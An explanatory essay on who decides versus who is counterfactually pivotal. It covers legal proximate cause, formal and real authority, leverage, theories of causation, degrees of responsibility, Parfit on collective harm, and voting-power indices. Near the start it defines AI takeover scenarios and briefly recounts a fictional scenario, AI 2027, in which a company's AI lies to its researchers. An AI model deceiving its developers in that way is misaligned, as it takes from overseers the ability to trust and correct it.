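# Who decides and who makes the difference: individual choices and the course of AI

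## What is the difference between taking a decision and changing the outcome?

A person can take a decision without changing the outcome, or the reverse. The *proximate decision-maker* is the person or body whose formal act immediately precedes and authorises an event, such as the minister who signs an order or the board that votes to dismiss a chief executive. A person is *counterfactually pivotal* if a different choice by that person would have changed the outcome, even after other people had reacted to it. Minutes and signatures usually show who the proximate decision-maker was. Identifying who was pivotal requires counterfactual reasoning, which is reasoning about what would have happened had something been different, and lawyers, philosophers, economists and historians have each developed ways of doing this.

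The distinction has a new use in forecasts about artificial intelligence. An AI takeover scenario is a written account of how AI systems, or a small group in control of them, might take power over everyone else. Some scenarios have a branch point, where the story splits into different endings. In *AI 2027*, researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, discover that their AI has been lying to them, and a few company leaders and defence officials choose between racing on and going back to a weaker model.

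Everyday cases are simpler. A widow who signs her meadow over to a neighbour is both the proximate decision-maker and pivotal, because her signature transfers the land and nobody else could have transferred it if she had refused. A clerk who approves a routine passport renewal is the proximate decision-maker but not pivotal, because a colleague would have approved the same form that afternoon if he had stayed at home. Other people are pivotal without any formal power. Suppose a nurse notices just before an operation that the patient is allergic to the planned anaesthetic and tells the surgeon, who cancels the operation. The surgeon had the authority to cancel, but would have gone ahead without the nurse's warning. A man who signs a petition to save a library a week after the council's final vote to keep it open neither decides the library's fate nor changes it.

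The surgeon was pivotal too, since he could have ignored the warning. The definition allows more than one person to be pivotal, and the surgeon's influence does not reduce the nurse's.

### "Proximate" in law

Lawyers use the word "proximate" in a different sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American courts usually ask two questions before holding someone liable for a harm. One is whether the act was a cause in fact. The standard way to decide this is the *but-for test*, which counts an act as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Many things pass this test. Sir Francis Drake's shrewdness and Henry VIII's obesity were probably both necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, but few people would call the obesity a cause.

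Courts therefore also decide how far along the chain of consequences liability should extend, by asking whether the act was the *proximate cause* of the harm. Some ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential American summary of the law of civil wrongs, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. *Court splits on rescue doctrine* (Garmisa, 2021) reports that the Restatement also criticises "proximate causation" as a poor name for such limits. In *Palsgraf*, a famous New York case, Judge Andrews wrote that the law "arbitrarily declines to trace a series of events beyond a certain point" (reproduced in *Proximate Causation*, part of an open casebook from H2O).

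A proximate cause in this sense need not be near the injury. *Proximate Cause Explained*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, recounts how a man named Markowitz sold a rifle to a minor. Months later a boy found the hidden rifle and took turns with a friend shooting at a paper target on a cellar door. A shot went through the door and blinded a seven-year-old on the other side in his left eye. The court awarded the child's father $23,000 against Markowitz, although the boys with the rifle were much closer to the injury than he was. Another H2O text warns students that, despite the word "proximate", the defendant's act is often not the nearest link in space or time.

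The proximate decision-maker, by contrast, is simply the one nearest to the outcome, and the label doesn't imply blame. Abrams (2023) reads the legal term in a similar way in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*. On this reading, one cause is more proximate than another when the other's influence runs through it, much as New York is nearer to Boston than Philadelphia is. The nurse's warning stopped the operation through the surgeon, so the surgeon is the more proximate of the two.

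### Formal and real authority

Even within a single organisation, the person who signs off on a decision may not have made it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board but limited control of it. Top executives may dominate the board, yet they often approve their divisions' proposals with little scrutiny. A country's president has real authority over only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

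The two economists traced the gap to information. In their model a principal (a chief executive, say) employs an agent (a division manager) to find a project. There are at least three candidates, they look alike at first, and some would be bad enough that a person who knows nothing prefers doing nothing to picking blind. Each party can spend effort on finding out. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, the agent with probability *e*. If the principal knows, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent knows, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, because their interests overlap to some degree and overruling him would mean choosing in the dark. Her expected payoff is

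*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the profit from the project she would like best, *α* is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the agent's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own effort. The middle term covers the cases in which the agent has real authority. Suppose she has a 20% chance of knowing the projects and he has a 90% chance. Then his preference settles the matter 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and hers 20% of the time, and in the remaining 8% nothing goes ahead. She holds the formal authority throughout.

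Several common conditions lower *E* or make intervention harder. A boss who oversees too many activities has little time to study any of them, and an urgent decision leaves no time for inquiry. The subordinate also gains when several superiors must agree before they can intervene. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who wait for the finished document before they get involved. By then they can do little except accept it.

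### Leverage

Real authority concerns control over the decision. How much the decision then changes in the world is a further question, and a difference between two probabilities gives a rough answer. For an outcome O and a person choosing between A and B, her *leverage* is

leverage = P(O if she chooses A) − P(O if she chooses B)

with everyone else free to react to what she does. A leverage of 1 means that A guarantees the outcome and B rules it out. At 0 the choice makes no difference to the outcome, and a negative figure means that A makes it less likely. Most real cases lie somewhere in between, which is one reason to prefer a number to a plain yes or no on whether someone was pivotal.

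A person can have either leverage or real authority without having much of the other. A chief executive who approves a proposal she has not understood has no real authority over it, but her leverage over the project is 1 if her refusal would have stopped it. This is true however unlikely she was to refuse, because the formula compares only what would follow from each choice. The division manager who wrote the proposal has real authority over what his firm does, but he may have almost no leverage over what customers can buy if a competitor is about to sell them the same thing.

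David Lewis, whose work shaped the modern philosophical debate on causation, had a similar idea. He thought of a cause as something that makes a difference from what would have happened without it. For events that depend partly on chance, he required only that the event would have been much less likely without the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates this with a bomb that explodes if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks within ten minutes. A dial sets how many clicks are enough. Someone turns the dial so that an unlikely explosion becomes a likely one, and the bomb goes off. The explosion fails the but-for test because it might have happened anyway, but it meets Lewis's weaker condition because turning the dial made it much more likely. When it cannot be proved what would have happened, courts sometimes reason in a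 similar way and ask whether the harm would have been as likely without the act.

It is easy to get the two probabilities wrong. To estimate P(O if she chooses B), Lewis's rule is to hold history fixed up to the moment of choice and change only the choice, which here means the same product and the same competitors with a different answer from her. Using the share of past refusals after which O happened would make an executive look more influential than she is, because executives mostly refuse bad products, and rivals seldom copy those. We also have to specify what the alternative is. Suppose a defendant destroyed a ship's life preserver and a sailor drowned for want of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that taking away the defendant's act leaves open what to put in its place. It might be a sound preserver, or one that heavy seas would have wrecked anyway. Even a sound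 one would have helped only if somebody had thrown it far enough and in time. Any figure for leverage depends on judgments like these, so it is usually a rough estimate.

Having leverage over an outcome is also different from causing it. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, imagines two terrorists who each put an unreliable bomb on a different flight. One bomb explodes, the other does not, and a newspaper runs a headline about an airline bomb disaster. The terrorist whose bomb failed had raised the probability of that headline, but he did not cause it. He still had leverage over it, because leverage measures how much a choice affects the probability of an outcome when the person makes it.

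### Stating the outcome

Robertson (2009) describes the but-for test as a way to determine whether an identified candidate cause was necessary for an identified outcome. In a lawsuit, that outcome is the plaintiff's injury. In other settings, someone has to choose the outcome, and that choice can change the answer from one extreme to the other.

Suppose an executive approves a new product and her firm launches it at once. If she had refused, there was a 90% chance that a rival would have launched an equivalent within the year, but only a 5% chance that the rival would have been ready within a month. Her firm's version stores no data about its users, and there was a one-in-three chance that the rival's version would have done the same.

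| Outcome | Probability if she approves | Probability if she refuses | Her leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| This firm launches the product now | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Such a product exists within a month | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A version that stores no user data exists within the year | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Such a product exists within the year | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

All four figures apply to the same choice by the same person. Someone who credits her with the launch and someone who calls it inevitable may agree on every probability in the table.

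Her leverage depends heavily on how the rival would have reacted to her refusal. Suppose the rival shelved its own version because she had launched. Had she refused, it would have had every reason to carry on, so her leverage over whether such a product existed that year is 0.1. An analyst who removed only her approval and kept the rival's actual behaviour fixed would conclude that no such product would have existed without her, and would wrongly put her leverage at 1.

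Her refusal would mostly have changed when the product appeared and in what form, and only slightly whether it appeared at all. Lewis came to think that a theory of causation has to cover all three kinds of change. Without the hanging, the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly would still have died eventually, but at another time and in another way, and that is enough for the hanging to be a cause of his death. Lewis doubted that there is a settled answer to how much an event can change before it becomes a different event. He once postponed a seminar talk from October to December and still regarded it as the same talk, though the delay no doubt changed the discussion a good deal.

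Some lawyers have tried describing the outcome in great detail. Under the commentary to the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, the question is whether the harm would have occurred exactly where, when and how it did. This helps the but-for test handle overdetermination, in which two causes were each enough for the harm. Attention to timing also helps somewhat with preemption, in which a backup cause would otherwise have produced the harm. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if the description is detailed enough, everything seems to become a cause of everything else. For example, poison may work more slowly on a full stomach, so the victim's dinner would count as a cause of his death because it affected exactly when he died.

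An analyst can therefore make nearly anyone or almost no one pivotal, depending on how narrowly they describe the outcome. The best way to prevent this is to specify the outcome, including its date and important features, before estimating any probabilities, and to choose it for what is at stake. If the executive's product is a drug for a fatal disease, an eight-month delay means deaths, so her leverage of 0.95 over whether it exists within a month is worth knowing. The same figure would matter little if the product were a new shape of biscuit, because hardly anyone would mind the delay.

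## Who causes an outcome that would have happened anyway?

Two men on different rooftops, each unaware of the other, shoot a third man at the same moment. If either had not fired, the other's bullet would still have killed the victim. In this case of overdetermination, the but-for test implies that neither man caused the death, even though each inflicted a fatal wound.

Preemption involves a backup that turns out not to be needed. Suppose two assassins, a woman and her partner, both take aim at a dictator. The woman fires and kills him. Her partner sees her fire and holds back, but he would have shot the dictator if she had not. Since the dictator would have died anyway, the but-for test implies that she did not cause his death. Yet almost everybody would say that she killed him and that her partner did not.

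If everyone was certain to behave as described, none of these four people could have prevented the death. Philosophers and lawyers have nevertheless tried for decades to define causation so that the people responsible for the death count as its causes.

### Lewis's chains of dependence

David Lewis published the best-known counterfactual theory of causation in 1973. He explained claims about what would have happened in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. "If she had not fired, the dictator would have lived" is true if some world in which she does not fire and he lives is more like the actual world overall than any world in which she does not fire and he dies. One event *causally depends* on another if the first would not have happened without the second.

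So far this is the but-for test with a theory of what "would have" means. Lewis then added that one event causes another if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain depends on the one before.

This works for the backup assassin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the bullet in mid-air as the middle link between the woman's taking aim and the dictator's death. The bullet would not have been there if she had not taken aim. By the time it is in the air, her partner has already decided not to shoot, so without the bullet the dictator would have lived. Because both links hold, she caused his death. No similar chain runs from her partner's taking aim to the death.

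The argument needs a rule against *backtracking*, which here means reasoning that if the bullet had not been in the air, she could not have fired, and so her partner would have. Lewis's rule of holding history fixed applies to this case too. We remove only the bullet, so she still fired and her partner still decided not to.

Chains don't solve the case of the two shooters. If either bullet were removed in mid-air, the other would still kill the victim, so no chain runs from either shot to the death. Lewis set such cases aside as a poor test of any theory because he thought people have no clear judgment about them. But unanimous votes have the same structure, so anyone studying group decisions has to deal with these cases.

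A small change to the assassins' story also breaks the chain. Let the partner shoot as well, a second too late, so that his bullet passes through the place where the dictator had been standing. Now if her bullet had vanished in mid-air, his would have killed the dictator. She is still obviously the killer, but the death no longer depends on any link between her shot and the wound. (The textbook version has two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first.)

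Lewis first responded by comparing this story with one in which her partner is absent and she kills the dictator in exactly the same way. In that version, the death does depend on her shot. The process from trigger to wound is the same in both, so he proposed counting her as a cause in both. By the same reasoning, each of the two shooters is a cause, because each would have killed the victim in the same way if he had been alone.

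Lewis's later theory, causation as influence, also takes account of when and how the dictator died. If she had fired slightly earlier, the dictator would have died slightly earlier, while a similar change to her partner's late shot would have altered nothing. But a larger change to his shot, such as firing two seconds sooner, would have made his bullet arrive first. Lewis has to say that this change is too distant from what actually happened to count, and he needs some measure of distance to justify that.

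He also used influence to explain a case about authority. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. Soldiers obey the senior officer, so they advanced because of the major's order, and a different order from him would have produced a different response. His leverage depends on what he would have done instead. If the alternative was keeping quiet, the soldiers would presumably have advanced on the sergeant's order, so the major's leverage over the advance is 0. If the alternative was shouting "Retreat!", they would have retreated, so his leverage is 1.

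### Sets of conditions that were enough

A different approach is to identify the conditions that were together enough for an outcome, then examine what each contributed. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considered a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough for the fire. It was not sufficient by itself, because the fire also required inflammable material nearby and the absence of a good sprinkler in the right place. It was not necessary either, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire.

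Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, from the initials of "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". In symbols, *A* is an INUS condition of a result *P* if

(*A* and *X*) or *Y*

is necessary and sufficient for *P*, while neither *A* nor *X* is sufficient alone. For the fire, *A* is the short-circuit, *X* is the inflammable material and the missing sprinkler, and *Y* covers every other way in which the house could have caught fire.

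According to Mackie, people who say that *A* caused *P* usually mean more than this. They also mean that *A* happened, that *X* was present, and that every sufficient set that was present included *A*. The last requirement rules out both shooters as causes. Each man's shot, together with an unprotected victim in range, was enough for the death, so neither man's shot was part of every sufficient set. Mackie did not claim that his analysis covers everything people mean by "cause", and he accepted that some causes are redundant. But his basic account handles the shooters no better than the but-for test.

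It works better when one cause belongs to every sufficient set. Mackie describes a cricket team whose wicket-keeper is also a good batsman. An injury keeps him from batting in the second innings, and his substitute drops a catch that the wicket-keeper would have taken. Either setback was enough to lose the match, but the injury led to both, so it caused the defeat. Someone who had hired both shooters would be in the same position, because neither man would have been on a rooftop without her.

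The backup assassin is a harder case for Mackie than it looks. The woman's partner never fired, so the only complete set of conditions seems to include her shot. But his presence also guaranteed the death, because he had his gun aimed, ready to fire if she did not, and she was a good shot. If any set of facts that guarantees the result is "sufficient", one such set includes his readiness and leaves out her decision to fire. That gives him a claim to be a cause and undermines hers.

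Lawyers have developed an account that deals with both cases, called the NESS test, for *necessary element of a sufficient set*. An act is a cause if it was needed to make some set of actual conditions sufficient for the result, even if other sufficient sets were present at the same time. The test comes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and from Richard Wright, an American scholar of tort law. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces how Wright built on Hart and Honoré and on Mackie.

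Under the test, each shooter caused the death. Apart from the other man's shot, the conditions actually in place for each shooter included a loaded gun, a clear line of fire, a living victim and the pull of the trigger. Together these were enough to kill, but they would not have been enough without the pull of the trigger.

The assassin's partner fails the test because Wright counts a set of conditions as "sufficient" only if every step in the causal process actually took place. If the partner never fires, the process that would have led from his gun to the death never starts. If he fires too late, his bullet doesn't reach the dictator while the dictator is still alive, so in both cases only the assassin's shot belongs to a complete set.

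The test also covers people whose contributions were too small to do the damage alone. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case from 1904, 26 mill owners each discharged a trivial amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench ruined a neighbour's property. The court held that the owners had together caused the injury, though no single owner had. If 15 of the discharges would have been enough, then any mill and 14 others form a sufficient set, and those 14 would not be sufficient without it. Under the test, every owner therefore caused the harm, even though none could have prevented it alone.

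Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars regard Wright's analysis as an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. The main drawback of Wright's analysis is that applying it requires knowing which conditions were enough to produce the result. This is much harder to know when a government changes its policy than when someone is shot, because we know a lot about what bullets do.

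### Holding some facts fixed

In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl returned to counterfactuals, but allowed background conditions to be changed before testing whether the outcome depends on the act. Their definition uses a *structural model*, which is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. To find what would have happened, you set one variable to a new value, leave the other equations alone and calculate the rest.

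Let 1 mean that something happens and 0 that it does not. A model of the backup assassin needs four variables:

- *A* = 1 (the woman fires)
- *R* = 1 (her partner is ready to fire)
- *B* = *R* and not *A* (her partner fires if he is ready and she does not fire)
- *D* = *A* or *B* (the dictator dies if either of them fires)

If we set *A* to 0, *B* becomes 1 and the dictator still dies, so the but-for test wrongly implies that her shot was not a cause. Halpern and Pearl's method allows us to hold *B* at 0, its actual value, because her partner did not fire. Setting *A* to 0 then makes *D* equal to 0, which means the death depends on whether she shoots, so her shot is a cause.

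We also have to make sure that the same reasoning doesn't count her partner as a cause. If she does not fire, the death depends on whether he is ready. But the full definition in Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* also requires that his readiness still lead to the death when we return any of the steps in between to their actual values. The step in between is his shot, and in reality he did not shoot. If he is ready but neither of them fires, the dictator lives, so his readiness is not a cause.

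In the case of the two shooters, holding the other man's shot at its actual value does not show that either man is a cause, because that shot would have killed the victim anyway. The definition therefore also permits a contingency that did not happen. If the second man had not fired, the death would have depended on the first man, so the first man is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second.

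These verdicts depend on the modeller's choice of variables. Suppose the version in which the partner fires too late is modelled with only three variables: whether she fires, whether he fires and whether the dictator dies. The equation is then the same as for the two shooters, so her partner is wrongly classed as a cause. To avoid this, the model also needs a variable for whose bullet hit. In a story, we know which details to include because we already know who killed the dictator. An investigator who doesn't know that could get the wrong answer from a model that looks reasonable.

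Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the counterfactual approach has a deeper flaw, because the strategy that solves overdetermination and preemption gives the wrong results in other cases, including *switches*. Suppose a signalman sends a train down the left of two tracks, which join again before the station. If we hold fixed that no train was on the right-hand track and remove his decision to send it left, the train never arrives. Halpern and Pearl's original definition therefore counts him as a cause of its arrival. Most people would say that he only chose the route, since the train would have reached the station on either track.

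### Degrees of responsibility

Someone can therefore be a cause in a situation that is very different from the actual one, or in one that is almost the same. Chockler and Halpern turned that difference into a score. A cause's *degree of responsibility* is

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome would depend on it. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

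Their main example is an election in which Mr B beats Mr G. If Mr B wins 6–5, any one of his supporters could have made him lose by switching, so *k* is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If he wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) explains that five other people must switch before a particular voter becomes critical, so each voter scores 1/6. At 1001–0, each would score 1/501. People who voted for Mr G score 0 because they did not cause Mr B's victory.

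The scores are not shares of the credit. In the 6–5 election six people each score 1, and in the 11–0 election the scores add up to 11/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that although the degree of responsibility lies between 0 and 1, it does not behave like a probability at all. It can also be very different from leverage, even when everyone else was certain to act as described:

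| Person | Degree of responsibility | Leverage over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A supporter of the winner at 6–5 | 1 | 1 |
| A voter at 11–0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Either of the two shooters | 1/2 | 0 |
| The assassin who fires | 1/2 | 0 |
| Her partner, who does not | 0 | 0 |

The assassin's score follows Chockler and Halpern's treatment of Suzy and Billy, in which Suzy scores 1/2 and Billy 0. Removing her partner, a single change, would have made the death depend on her. But her score depends on which contingencies the model allows. If we may leave her partner on the roof and stipulate that he does not fire, we have changed nothing, because he did not actually fire. Then *k* is 0 and her score is 1, while her leverage is still 0.

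Uncertainty separates the two measures further. Suppose that when the first shooter fires, there is a 30% chance that the second will miss. His leverage is then 0.3. If the chance of a miss were only 1%, his leverage would be 0.01. In either case, if both bullets hit, his degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the score counts how many things would have to change and ignores how likely they were to change. (Voting-power indices, by contrast, average over the ways in which the other voters might vote.)

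The minutes of a meeting are also not enough to work out the score. The figure of 1/6 assumes that the eleven voters decided independently. If five of them always copied a respected colleague, they would have switched sides with her, turning the 11–0 win into a 5–6 defeat. The outcome would then have depended on her alone, and her score would be 1.

Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting, given what he knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten marksmen have a degree of blame of 1/10.

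From any one marksman's point of view, firing raises the chance of death from 90% to 100%, so his leverage happens to match his blame. But if each of the two shooters knew that the other would fire and hit, each would have a degree of blame of 1/2 and leverage of 0.

Neither score measures how badly someone behaved. Chockler and Halpern say that President Truman was, by their definitions, partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They add that deciding whether dropping the bombs was morally reprehensible would also require considering what else he could have done and what would have followed.

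### Harm that people do together

Each of the two shooters can argue that his shot did the victim no harm, because the victim would have died anyway. If both are right, nobody harmed him. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argued that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of each act on its own. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. The two men together harmed the victim, since he would have lived if neither had fired.

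Parfit also rejected the idea that each participant is responsible for a fixed share of the total, which would make two shooters guilty of half a killing each. He thought that when an individual does make a difference, we should compare what happened with what would have happened if that person had acted otherwise.

Four years later, in an unfinished draft called *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) changed his mind about groups and wrote that "the mistake was mine". He objected that what is true of a group may not be true of its members. For example, people who are each weak can be strong together. Likewise, two people can together bring about a worse outcome than they could have, even though each did the best he could given what the other was doing. So the fact that the shooters together acted wrongly does not explain why either of them deserves blame.

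His new explanation relied on what each man intended and had reason to expect. Someone who is wrong about the facts can act badly without doing any harm, or do harm without acting badly. Parfit applied this to three versions of the shooting:

- **Neither man knows about the other.** Each intends to kill and has every reason to think that his shot will do it. Each is as much to blame as a successful murderer.
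- **They agreed in advance that both would shoot.** Neither would have fired without the other's agreement, so when they made the agreement the death was not yet overdetermined. By agreeing, each man made it likely that the other would shoot, and that was wrong.
- **There was no agreement, but each is certain that the other will shoot.** Now neither expects to shorten the victim's life. Whether they are to blame depends on why they fire. They might be following orders, for example, or each might want to spare the other from being the only killer.

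The second version shows that a person can lose the power to change an outcome over time. Each man could probably have prevented the killing by refusing to join the plan, but neither could prevent it once they were on the rooftops.

Parfit's explanation also means that we don't need to settle which man killed the victim. He preferred a view of desert he called Kantian, on which how much blame you deserve depends only on what you intended and tried to do, to the view that it depends partly on the harm you caused. A parent who runs upstairs after leaving a baby in the bath may feel that he doesn't yet know how badly he has behaved. Parfit thought we should resist that feeling, because whether the baby has drowned is a matter of luck. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's earlier view of groups. It appeals to intentions, which it takes to affect whether people are liable to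 punishment or have to pay compensation.

A defender of the 1984 view can reply that considering only people's intentions misses something. Suppose thousands of people pollute a lake so heavily that more pollution would make it no worse. Each knows that the others will continue, none wishes any harm, and stopping would be a small burden for each of them. On Parfit's later view, none of them may be acting wrongly, yet the lake is ruined and together they could have saved it. We need to be able to say that, and we can do so by making a claim about the group.

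The later Parfit could accept much of this reply. He still accepted that people can together act wrongly when none of them does so individually. But he argued that groups make no decisions beyond those of their members, so no polluter can work out what to do from a claim about the group. He had a separate argument about what each person should do when the outcome is not quite settled. If stopping requires no sacrifice and there is the slightest chance that enough others will stop too, each person should stop, because stopping cannot make things worse and might make them better. If stopping does require a sacrifice, the chance has to be large enough to justify it. This argument seems the better guide to individual choices, while the 1984 view remains a good description of what went wrong.

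### Causing an outcome and being able to prevent it

Wright's test and Halpern and Pearl's definition agree about the cases where the but-for test fails. In one case both shooters are causes, and in the other the woman who fired is a cause but her partner is not. The people who count as causes can also be answerable for what they did, whether we judge them by their part in the death or by their intentions, but neither being a cause nor being answerable gives them leverage over the outcome.

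If someone had known about the two gunmen and persuaded one of them to stay at home, the victim would still have died. The persuader would have removed one cause of the death without preventing it. So even when a person causes an outcome, talking her out of it might not have prevented it. That depends on who else was ready to act and what they would have done after she refused.

The degree of responsibility helps somewhat here. If *k* other votes had to change before the outcome depended on a voter, then *k* + 1 people, including her, would have had to vote differently to prevent it. Each of the eleven voters helped to cause the 11–0 result, but anyone hoping to overturn it had to win over six of them.

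The assassin's partner did not cause the dictator's death, but a bodyguard who wants to prevent it cannot ignore him, because he will shoot if only the assassin changes her mind. If he has already gone home, the dictator's survival depends on whether she shoots.

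## How much does one vote in a committee count?

Suppose a committee of ten votes 6–4 to continue a project, as the committee in *AI 2027* does. Whether any one of the six could have stopped it alone depends on the default, which is what happens to the project if neither side gets enough votes.

If stopping the project needs six votes and one of the six members who voted to continue changes her mind, the vote is 5–5 and the project continues. Two of them would have to switch to stop it, so no member is pivotal alone and each of the six has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If continuing needs six votes, one switch stops the project, so each of the six is pivotal. Some committees instead give the chair a casting vote in a tie. If the chair is one of the six, she can stop the project by switching, because she then breaks the tie in favour of stopping. If any of the others switches, she breaks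 the tie in favour of continuing.

| Rule | If one of the six switches | Who is pivotal | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping needs six votes | The project continues | Nobody | 1/2 each |
| Continuing needs six votes | The project stops | All six | 1 each |
| The chair breaks ties | The project stops only if the chair switches | The chair | 1 for the chair, 1/2 for the other five |

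The votes are the same in every row, so the differences in who could have stopped the project come entirely from the rule.

### The chance of casting the deciding vote

A committee member who doesn't know how the others will vote can still ask how likely her vote is to decide the outcome. The Banzhaf measure calculates this probability by assuming that everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin. According to Napel's *Voting Power* (2017), Lionel Penrose first proposed the measure in 1946, and it became popular after John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

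If continuing needs six votes, her vote is decisive when exactly five of the other nine vote to continue. There are 126 ways to choose those five, and 512 ways in which nine people can vote, so the probability is

C(9,5)/2⁹ = 126/512 ≈ 25%

If stopping needs six votes, she is decisive when exactly four of the others vote to continue. That can also happen in 126 ways, so the measure is the same under both rules, even though the rules led to opposite verdicts on the 6–4 vote.

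Where members have different numbers of votes, power can differ from voting weight. Napel describes a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two make a majority, so all three are equally powerful. A member can also have votes but no power. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, one voter controls eight votes and another controls three. If the first always casts his eight together, the second can never change the result. The second voter still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 when they vote the same way, because his three votes would have decided the result if the first voter had split his votes 4–4.

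*The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) defines a voter's power the same way as leverage, but with the other votes held constant.

The coin tosses matter a great deal to the result. Suppose each of the other nine independently votes to continue with probability 0.9, and continuing needs six votes. The chance that exactly five of them do so is

126 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.7%

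If stopping needs six votes, the figure is lower still, at about 0.08%, because five of the nine would have to vote against continuing.

Both calculations assume that the members decide independently. In practice they often read the same papers and listen to the same experts. Suppose all ten read a test report that is equally likely to be reassuring or alarming. Each votes to continue with probability 0.9 if it is reassuring and 0.1 if it is alarming. Before the report arrives, each member is equally likely to vote either way, as with the coins. But the chance that a given vote will be decisive is now about 0.4% instead of 25%, because the other nine rarely split almost evenly.

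Pressure to agree has a similar effect. If the other nine vote with the chair half the time, and otherwise vote independently as before, the 0.7% falls to less than 0.4%. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2013) extends the Banzhaf measure to cover this kind of voting. Zwillinger asks, for example, how much more unified the Republicans in the 2013 US Senate would have had to be to match the Democrats' power to end a debate.

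But shared information doesn't always make a single vote matter less. Suppose four in five reports persuade every member to continue, and the rest leave each member to decide by coin toss. Each member still votes to continue 90% of the time, but now has about a 5% chance of being decisive, because the others split evenly more often than they would if everyone decided separately.

A member can also use social pressure to her advantage by speaking before the vote. Suppose stopping a project needs six votes, and the committee is heading for 6–4 to continue, with her in the majority. If only she switches, the vote is 5–5 and the project continues. But suppose she announces her switch beforehand, and each of the other five in the majority independently has a 10% chance of following her. If none of the four who want to stop changes sides, there is a 41% chance that at least one member follows her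 and the project stops.

### Joining one at a time

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. They imagined members declaring their support for a motion one by one. The pivotal member is the one whose support first completes the majority, and a member's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the share of all possible orderings in which she is that person. For a committee of *n* members, it is the sum of

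*s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*!

over every group that would lose without her and win with her, where *s* is the size of the group before she joins.

With ten equal members and a threshold of six, the pivotal member is whoever joins sixth. Each member is equally likely to be sixth, so each scores 1/10. A chair with a casting vote is pivotal if she joins either fifth or sixth, so she scores 2/10, and each of the others scores about 0.09. These scores always sum to 1, but the Banzhaf figures need not, because each is a separate probability. For ten equal members, the Banzhaf figures sum to about 2.5.

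Napel suggests that the order in which members join a majority matters because the last supporter needed is the least enthusiastic and so can demand the most in return. The Shapley–Shubik index therefore suits a motion whose details are still open to bargaining. The Banzhaf measure fits better when somebody outside the committee has fixed the proposal and members can only vote yes or no.

### Do power indices ignore what people want?

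The standard objection to both indices is that they leave out the members' preferences. Suppose continuing needs six votes, five members are certain to vote for it and four are certain to vote against. The tenth member then decides the outcome, but the Banzhaf measure still gives her 25%, the same as everyone else.

Data from real elections strengthen the objection. If a million people voted by tossing coins, the margin would typically be about a tenth of a percentage point. Gelman and colleagues point out that large elections are usually decided by much more, and that none of about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives in a century was tied. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested the coin-tossing model on American and European elections and rejected it. The model predicts that a single vote is a tenth as likely to be decisive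 in an electorate 100 times larger, but in the data it was roughly a hundredth as likely.

Defenders reply that the indices describe a voting rule, which has to serve for many decisions whose supporters nobody can predict. Napel accepts that an index may help little in forecasting a particular vote, but thinks it is still useful for comparing the roles that a constitution gives different members, or for finding out who would lose from a change in the rules. *Voting in the European Union* likewise treats the Banzhaf index only as a measure of potential power.

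*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment that supports this narrower claim. Subjects bargained with blocks of votes in supervised online chat rooms, in a design meant to remove political forces other than vote-trading. Two standard indices reflected the power of the blocks, while other indices and simple proportionality did not. But the design removed much of what the critics say the indices leave out, so the result does little to answer them.

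The reply works for someone designing a committee, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular person was pivotal in a particular vote, because by then there is usually some evidence about what the other members wanted. It is better to use that evidence to estimate how they would have voted than to assume that each was equally likely to vote either way.

### Credit that adds up to too much

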